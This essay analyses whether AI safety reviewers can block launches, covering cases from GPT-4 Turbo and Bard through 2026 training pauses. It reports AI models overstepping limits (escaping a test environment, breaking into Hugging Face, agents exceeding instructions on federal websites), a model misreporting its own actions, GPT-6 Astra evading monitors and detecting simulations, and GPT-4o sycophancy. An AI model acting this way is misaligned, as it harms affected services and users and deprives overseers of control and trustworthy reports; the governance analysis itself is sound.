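Peters does not name the model, but testimony from another witness, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, identifies it. In 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the company's independent directors. It included a section on "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", where DSB stands for Deployment Safety Board. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about that section and called the episode "the Turbo matter".

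Sutskever's evidence is much weaker than Murati's. All the screenshots in that section came from her, and he had not spoken to Kwon. When the lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, he said, "I don't know." He also admitted that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, though he thought he knew at the time. The two accounts should therefore be counted as one, from Murati, who spoke to both Altman and Kwon herself.

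Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended to the jury that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts the most important one.

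A former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model. SarkariForms, a site that published a summary of her testimony, links the false statement to a launch in India. That link may come from confusion with the Bing trial a year earlier.

In their reported testimony, neither Murati nor Sutskever described a fault in GPT-4 Turbo or gave the length of the review. A completed review also does not prove much about the model. Lopatto (2026) reports that Helen Toner, another former director, described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

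In the exchanges reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman answered questions about his honesty in general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence of why the accounts differed, since a chief executive can also misunderstand or misremember a lawyer's advice.

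The review took place because Murati asked Kwon. If she had believed what she was told, the board would have had no chance to use a veto. Anyone who can declare a review unnecessary can therefore take away the reviewers' power without overruling them. OpenAI's later rules partly close this gap by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide in doubtful cases whether the rules apply.

### Bard and the edited risk assessment

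At Google, the reviewers saw the company's chatbot, Bard, and objected, and their manager then changed what they had written. Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. Google announced Bard in early February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Google's Responsible Innovation group reviewed new AI products for possible harms. Its reviewers could make recommendations, but senior leaders decided whether to launch Bard. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Nico Grant and Karen Weise, New York Times, 2023) reported that two reviewers examined Bard in March, believed that it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and recommended blocking its release.

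*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Davey Alba and Julia Love, Bloomberg, 2023) describes other employees' experiences with Bard. One asked how to land a plane and received advice that would have led to a crash. Another said Bard's answers about scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. In February, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in a large internal message group and asked colleagues not to launch it.

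The group's director, Jen Gennai, then changed the reviewers' document. Two people familiar with the process told Grant and Weise that she took out the recommendation and played down the risks. Google launched Bard a few days or weeks later.

Gennai confirmed that she had made changes but described them differently. She told the New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger safeguards and warnings to users.

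Both sides agree that the reviewers' document changed before the senior leaders decided, but they disagree about whether the new version was more accurate. Google has not published either version, so outsiders can't compare them.

Google took some precautions at launch, limiting access to Bard and labelling it an experiment, and neither newspaper reported that Bard's advice had injured anyone. Two months later Google dropped the waiting list and offered Bard in about 180 countries. In this way, approval for a small experiment can become approval for a mass product unless somebody repeats the review before each expansion.

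A veto would have changed the result only if someone willing to use it had held it. The two reviewers wanted to block Bard and presumably would have. But a company that gave its safety group a veto would probably give it to the group's director. Gennai held that post and, judging by her later defence of the launch, would not have blocked it, so the reviewers would still have been unable to stop it.

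Google could also have taken the simpler step of requiring the director to forward the reviewers' original text with her comments beside it. The leaders might still have approved the launch, but they would have known that the two people who examined Bard had advised against it. Whoever edits the report can therefore hold real authority over the decision.

Something similar may have happened higher up at OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The approval document may have been accurate, but the directors relied on a spoken summary from the person they were supposed to oversee. Although they could replace him, they could not check his statement without asking someone else.

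### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. It was the first big launch under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had introduced in draft in December 2023. OpenAI's leadership made the release decision, and it still makes such decisions today.

Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that OpenAI staff had about a week to test for catastrophic risks. Some of them felt pressure to hurry through the new procedure to meet the launch date, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

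In *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal reported that the period was nine days, and that staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Those results indicated that the model was safe enough to release, but according to her sources, a later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds.

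OpenAI told the Washington Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that they had completed the tests, but that the schedule was tight and the company should not work that way again. OpenAI also held back some of the speech features for further safety work.

The later finding about persuasion might not have been enough to stop the launch. In its full safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model just inside the "medium" band for persuasion and low in the other categories. The rules at the time allowed the release of a model rated medium. If Seetharaman's sources meant this rating, the rushed tests produced a wrong result, but the model could still have been released if they had been accurate.

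Other harms of the launch are in dispute. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. They allege that the company compressed months of planned testing into a week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if the parents are right about the testing, another month of testing for catastrophic risks might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

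OpenAI's test periods seem to have become shorter since GPT-4. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Cristina Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that staff and outside testers had only days to test some models, and that some testers had less than a week for its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

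An example with invented numbers shows why both sides could be right. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 2,000 long conversations, and testers can hold 300 a day. In a week they hold 2,100 conversations, and the chance that they see the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,100, or about 65%. In 30 days the chance rises to about 99%. An automated system holding 3,000 conversations a day would almost certainly run into the fault within a week.

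However, the automated system also has to recognise the fault when it appears, and people usually have to decide beforehand what it should look for. Automation saves less time on the kind of work described by the tester who found new abilities after two months, because people doing that work learn what to look for as they go along. Criddle also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said these versions were basically identical to the final model.

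A veto would probably not have stopped the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, because the tests had found no reason to veto it. A release gate that required finished tests would not have stopped it either, because the staff had finished them. A guaranteed minimum testing period would have given the staff time to check their results. A right to delay the release would have done the same if somebody had been willing to use it when the launch party was already planned.

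### The update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after starting to release it. It then published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them when the model should not.

By then OpenAI was updating the model in ChatGPT every few months. Before each update, staff ran automated tests and safety checks, and experienced testers talked to the new version to see whether anything seemed wrong. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Company staff weighed the results and decided whether to release the update, while the testers could give their opinion but not block the release.

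The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no automated test for sycophancy then, so the testers had no score to weigh against the favourable results. OpenAI does not blame a deadline or say how long the testing lasted.

The company says it could either hold back the update because of the testers' subjective impressions or release it because of the measurements. It began releasing the update on 24 April and later called this "the wrong call".

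Within days users were posting examples of the model praising absurd plans. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April as a quick fix. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In training this version, OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks can teach a model to agree. The A/B test then in effect measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had partly trained to please them, so its favourable result was poor evidence against the testers' doubts.

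OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries later reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users. Several employees told them that the team had created an internal channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, although it still was not quantified.

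A veto for the testers could well have changed the result. They noticed something wrong before the launch and could have held the update while somebody built a test for flattery. The delay would have done little harm, because the old version was working and few customers were waiting for the new one.

But the testers would have had to stop an update because of a feeling. OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If only one in three of the updates they doubted was bad, vetoing all of them would have delayed two good updates for each bad one. That may be worthwhile when a delay lasts a week, but it may not be when an update contains an urgent fix.

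OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also said that it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and let some users try new versions early. These changes make it easier for a warning like the testers' to stop a launch, but the testers still have to persuade whoever gives the approval.

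### Which cases become public

All five cases became public because something had already gone wrong, either between people or with the product. Former and current employees talked to reporters about Bing, Bard and the first GPT-4o launch. The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo came from a lawsuit, and OpenAI explained its April update after users had ridiculed it. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) fits the same pattern, drawing on emails from staff who worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

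When a company quietly stops a launch, there are no angry users and employees have little reason to call a journalist. Public reports can therefore greatly overstate how often leaders reject safety objections. Suppose safety staff object to 100 launches, and leaders accept 80 of the objections and reject 20. If 5% of the accepted objections and 40% of the rejected ones become public, the public learns of four launches that were stopped and eight that went ahead. A newspaper reader would conclude that leaders reject two-thirds of objections, when they reject one-fifth.

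Some delayed or stopped launches become public. Besides the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, the company cancelled a planned release in September 2026 after safety tests (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). But there is no reason to think these are the only ones.

Other missing cases would make the companies look worse. Staff who expect to be overruled may never write down their objections. Reviewers with too little time may miss a fault that harms users, and nobody may trace the harm back to the launch. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often review fails, and it could overstate or understate the problem.

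Evidence from lawsuits is also selective, because the parties choose which episodes and witnesses to present. Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for broken safety promises and no reason to ask about launches that went well. Murati and Sutskever both run companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons both to criticize and to protect the company. Testifying under oath gives witnesses a strong reason not to lie, but the episodes they describe may still be atypical.

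Nobody can rerun these launches with a veto in place, so any judgment about what a veto would have changed is an informed guess. A company could provide much better evidence by keeping a register of every review that records the reviewers' original recommendation, how many days they had, the final decision and any harm discovered within the following year. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to publish such a register.

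## Models and training runs that were held back

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, cancelled the release of a new model and shelved a plan for sexual content in ChatGPT. It announced most of these decisions itself. In another case, the US government reportedly decided which customers could use an OpenAI model.

### The August 2026 pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had not named the other four. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

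OpenAI first responded by stopping its most capable models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

A second concern arose on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as enough reason to pause, without requiring proof that Astra was dangerous.

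On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger pause, in which it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not give the dates of the two weeks. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai.

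It is unclear who made the decision. Altman announced the pause and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters, but in its two August statements OpenAI did not say who decided or mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its expanded monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.1% of OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter to June, which one source put at $12.3 billion. The lost research time may have cost far more, but OpenAI has not published an estimate.

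OpenAI's rule about halting work on Critical models explains only part of the pause. The company had already stopped some work right after the break-in, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 5 August, two days before the announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

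Some people doubted that safety was the real reason. 刘 described online commenters who called the pause marketing, or suspected that laboratories would use safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Others asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had finished the security work. These doubts are hard to settle, because a company can issue the same statement whether it stopped a run for being dangerous or for being disappointing. However, OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid any delay, since its investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

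OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might warrant a Critical rating. By then the company had confirmed the rating and added protections, including monitoring of all outside use of the model with tools. The Critical rating therefore made release subject to conditions, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met them.

### Pauses that no threshold required

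OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed hours earlier that its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that about four weeks later, on 23 October, the company announced it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access.

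Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents in which its own models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It disclosed the pause in early September. Anthropic paused even though it had removed a commitment to do so from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

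Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's case supports his point, because no rule required its leaders to pause and they could have chosen to continue.

A smaller case shows how a company can stop a model before the public hears of it. In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The trial was small and closely monitored, so stopping it upset few people.

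OpenAI has also delayed releases before. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, to give staff time for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company's reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI released the model the following month.

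### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failures are more dangerous together. If an agent asked to tidy one folder also deletes files from another, an honest report gives the user a chance to restore them, while a false report may hide the loss until somebody needs the files.

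OpenAI cancelled a new AI model after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but the reports do not establish who made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership would normally decide, although the board's Safety and Security Committee could also have stopped the release.

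OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 at an awkward time, just before DevDay, its annual event for developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. It also cites a report of a fall in Asian chip stocks as a sign that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. The timing and these reactions make it less likely that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, but they don't rule out that the model had other faults.

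OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the failings. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new version than under the October plan, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought the cancellation was right and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI avoided wrongly approving the model or wrongly rejected it.

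OpenAI's decisions in September also suggest that it gives a lot of weight to whether a model is better or worse than the one before. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI released it anyway. GPT-6.1 then behaved worse in the ways that the monitors are supposed to catch, and OpenAI held it back.

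Another tester can reach a different result. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson noted that the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, although the institute still found the behaviour concerning. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days by then.

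### Sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults starting in December. OpenAI later moved the date to early 2026, saying it first needed to get better at estimating users' ages.

That same October, OpenAI set up a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. The council could advise, but OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. The council's members reportedly opposed the plan for sexual content. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

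The advisers got the result they wanted, but their objection may not have caused it. Some staff and investors reportedly had doubts too, and OpenAI was trying to concentrate on its main products. OpenAI could also revive the indefinitely shelved plan, and the council has no known power to prevent that.

### Government approval of access to GPT-5.6

Earlier in 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted government limits on access to GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the model would start as a restricted preview, with the federal government approving access "customer-by-customer", according to company memos first reported by The Information. Officials had become alarmed after briefings and early previews suggested that the model's cyber abilities matched those of Anthropic's most capable models.

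OpenAI could propose customers, but the government could in effect veto access for each one. It is less clear that the government had formal authority to do this. The restriction came out of talks with two White House offices, while the official process for reviewing models before release was voluntary and still unfinished. OpenAI may have complied because it had too much at stake in Washington to refuse easily.

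Altman told staff that screening individual customers was "not our preferred long-term model". OpenAI hoped for permission to release the model more widely within a few weeks if the first trials went well. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety measures, accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous products but called the method "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export-control order against Anthropic, so the two companies faced different procedures for similar risks.

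OpenAI had already decided on the August delay to Astra when it told the government. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan.

### A veto, or advice that leaders accepted?

These cases have some features in common, but no single feature appears in all of them.

| What OpenAI held back | Limit set in advance | Evidence | Recent incident | Result |
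|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training, August | Yes, for Astra's cyber ability | Preliminary tests and the break-in | Hugging Face | Two weeks for models close to release, longer for the largest run |
| Frontier training, September | None announced | Agents' behaviour on federal websites | The same behaviour | About four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A safety "bar", with no published pass mark | Two alignment evaluations | Federal websites | Cancelled, with a successor in November |
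| Long-running internal model | No test covered the problem | Behaviour that staff saw in use | None outside the company | Access paused, then restored |
| Sexual content | None published | Advisers' judgment and doubts about age checks | None named as the reason | Shelved |
| Wide access to GPT-5.6 | None published | Briefings and early previews | None named as the reason | Restricted preview |

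In August, OpenAI knew what to do when the Astra results came in because it had a published threshold. Most of the other decisions did not depend on one, and more often there was some kind of concrete evidence. Researchers could point to test results for GPT-6.1, whereas the testers who felt uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 had no score to show. Recent accidents probably helped too, since bad test results were harder to dismiss as something that only happens in a lab after the Hugging Face break-in.

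Leaders also seem to have been receptive to safety staff who recommended a pause that summer, since they had publicly accepted much of the case for one. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. In August, Altman said that safety mattered more than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

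A clear case of a veto would be one where the chief executive wanted a launch, the safety team refused, and the product stayed unreleased. As far as the public record shows, none of OpenAI's own decisions described here fits. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 comes closest, because the launch was near and stopping it hurt the company commercially. But if Altman read the results and agreed with the researchers, they influenced his decision rather than vetoing the launch.

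Jain's safety team may still have had real authority over the launch, if everyone knew that a bad enough result would end it. Nobody would then have needed to overrule anyone, and outsiders would have seen the same thing as if the executives had decided freely.

Safety staff have firmer authority to pause a training run or an evaluation. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, a sign that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to persuade an executive first. OpenAI's description does not give them the right to keep the activity stopped, and it does not cover launch decisions.

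The executives' agreement matters because they could change their minds. If a rival gained a large lead or investors became more impatient, the same test results might lead a company to release the model with a warning. The 2026 cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic can act on safety findings even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a chief executive disagreed.

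### Should a private company make this decision?

Jackson, writing in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 but argued that the company should not have been the one to decide. He objected to OpenAI in particular because it had repeatedly failed to secure its models and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

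Jackson's main argument is that any AI company has a financial reason to judge a risky model safe, because having the best model on the market wins customers. Even if OpenAI resists that temptation and delays a release, a competitor may use the time to get ahead, and companies that are further behind have even more reason to take risks. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

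Several academics made a similar case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the cancellation but called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to write enforceable rules, and said slowing AI development was not the point. Baronchelli favoured slowing deployment while research into the risks continued.

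One reader of Jackson's article replied that because OpenAI had created the model, only OpenAI could decide not to release it. This is a reasonable defence of a company's right to withhold its own product, but it does not answer Jackson, because a government could have the power to forbid a release without the power to force one. OpenAI could then still have cancelled GPT-6.1 by itself, and would have needed permission only to release it.

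A more serious objection is that governments may decide badly. The GPT-5.6 restrictions showed that officials could act quickly, but also without clear standards or equal treatment. In August, companies still did not know how long the planned federal review would take, who would examine the models or what would count as a serious enough national risk. Officials also have their own incentives. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A government that thinks this way might approve a model that a cautious company would hold back.

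Officials would also need their own evidence. If they relied on OpenAI's tests, the company would keep much of the real authority even though officials held the formal authority. The UK institute has shown that a public body can test a frontier model and reach less favourable conclusions than the developer. But it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks after the launch, and a government would need such results beforehand to stop a release.

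The companies have asked for some outside control. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Such a mechanism would address Jackson's worry about competitors, because a company that paused would know its rivals had to pause too. It would also suit a company that wanted to slow down without losing customers.

Supporters of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in Congress want companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to material from Representative Lieu's office. That ability would help once someone had decided to stop a model, but it would leave open Jackson's question of who should decide. The strongest argument for giving governments a role is that a company's willingness to stop a model can depend on who runs the company.

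## Who approves the safety team's own work

Safety staff also need approval for work they want to start. They may need chips for an experiment, permission to show results to people outside the company, or a manager's agreement to warn the police about a user. An experiment can't run without chips, so it stalls if nobody decides, whereas a launch may go ahead anyway. Leaders can therefore block safety work without refusing it, by leaving a request unanswered or moving the people who made it to another team.

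### Computing power

Safety research often uses the same scarce chips as product development. To test whether a training method makes a large model more honest, researchers may have to train the model several times, and other teams cannot use those chips in the meantime.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over the four years.

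The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink as the company bought more. Hypothetically, if OpenAI had 100,000 chips then, it owed the team 20,000. If it later had 500,000, those 20,000 would be only 4% of the total but would still satisfy the promise. The announcement also included no yearly schedule, so a manager could turn down a request in the first year and point out that three years remained.

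Fortune reported in May 2024 that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its share never came close to 20%. The magazine relied on about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, October 2024).

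Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its work into other research groups. The company described this as a way to integrate safety more deeply into its research. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. According to Fortune, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August.

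Leaders who refuse such requests can have good reasons. A new team may not have enough experiments ready to use 20% of a company's chips, which would leave some idle. Some research that makes models more capable also makes them easier to control. But OpenAI chose the 20% figure itself, and it could have announced a smaller share that grew with the team.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised computing power but needed its own budget for it. A team with its own budget can start an experiment without asking, and a manager who objects has to take the chips away. If the team has only a promise, it has to ask each time, and somebody senior has to choose between its request and product work that has a launch date. Fortune described Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, as frequently having to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

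OpenAI does not appear to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research in 2026. Its expanded monitoring needs about 20% extra, but that is part of running a model, and the safety team can't redirect those chips to a study of why models deceive people. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI gives both monitoring and safety research ample computing power, or monitors heavily while its researchers struggle to get chips.

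### The team's existence and reporting line

A reorganisation can end a safety project without anyone judging the project itself. The researchers get a new manager with different priorities, and the executive who approved their work may have left.

OpenAI made two such changes in July 2026. The first put safety and research under one leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Stan noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

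The second change affected the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment.

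OpenAI and the Financial Times both said that separate senior people were responsible for separate risks. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since leaving Anthropic in February, moved to the narrower subject of AI self-improvement. The dispute is over whether these people still form a team, and OpenAI could settle much of it by publishing who belongs to Preparedness and what they decide together.

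Dividing the work could cause people to miss risks that involve more than one subject. For example, a model might be fairly good at both stealing passwords and training other models. The cybersecurity lead finds that it can break into only poorly protected systems. The self-improvement lead finds that it could train a better version of itself, but only with far more computing power than OpenAI would give it. Each result is reassuring, but someone who read both would order a test of whether the model could steal access to that computing power.

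A single team can also apply the same standard of evidence to every risk, so that "strong evidence" means the same thing in a biology report as in a cybersecurity report. If one danger suddenly grows, the head of the team can move testers to it within a day. The team can take on a new danger that fits none of the existing subjects, whereas separate leads may each assume that it is someone else's job.

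OpenAI may still have these advantages, because Jain oversees all the leads and the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to read the reports on every major model. That depends largely on how much detail they receive. If each lead sends Jain a one-page summary, the sentence about stolen passwords may be cut. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the more subjects Jain has to follow, the more real authority passes to the people who report to her.

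Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cited the Financial Times. A cybersecurity specialist who works beside the engineers can hear about a risky change on the day they make it and suggest a repair while it is still easy, whereas a specialist in a central team may first see the change in a launch document. The Next Web wrote that a central team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organisations have divided their work for this reason.

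OpenAI's decision to slow its work on Astra in August gives this defence some support. The company acted on an alarming result within days of the reported reorganisation, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from responding. However, the old team may have designed the tests, and one episode so soon after the change is weak evidence of how the arrangement will work in a year.

The new reporting line also makes Glaese responsible for both sides when a research project and a safety project need the same chips. She can settle such conflicts quickly, and a leader who cares about safety might give safety projects more chips than a divided management would. But nobody at her level now has the sole job of arguing for safety. Her title alone doesn't breach the European code's rule on separating roles, because OpenAI could give the monitoring role to somebody else.

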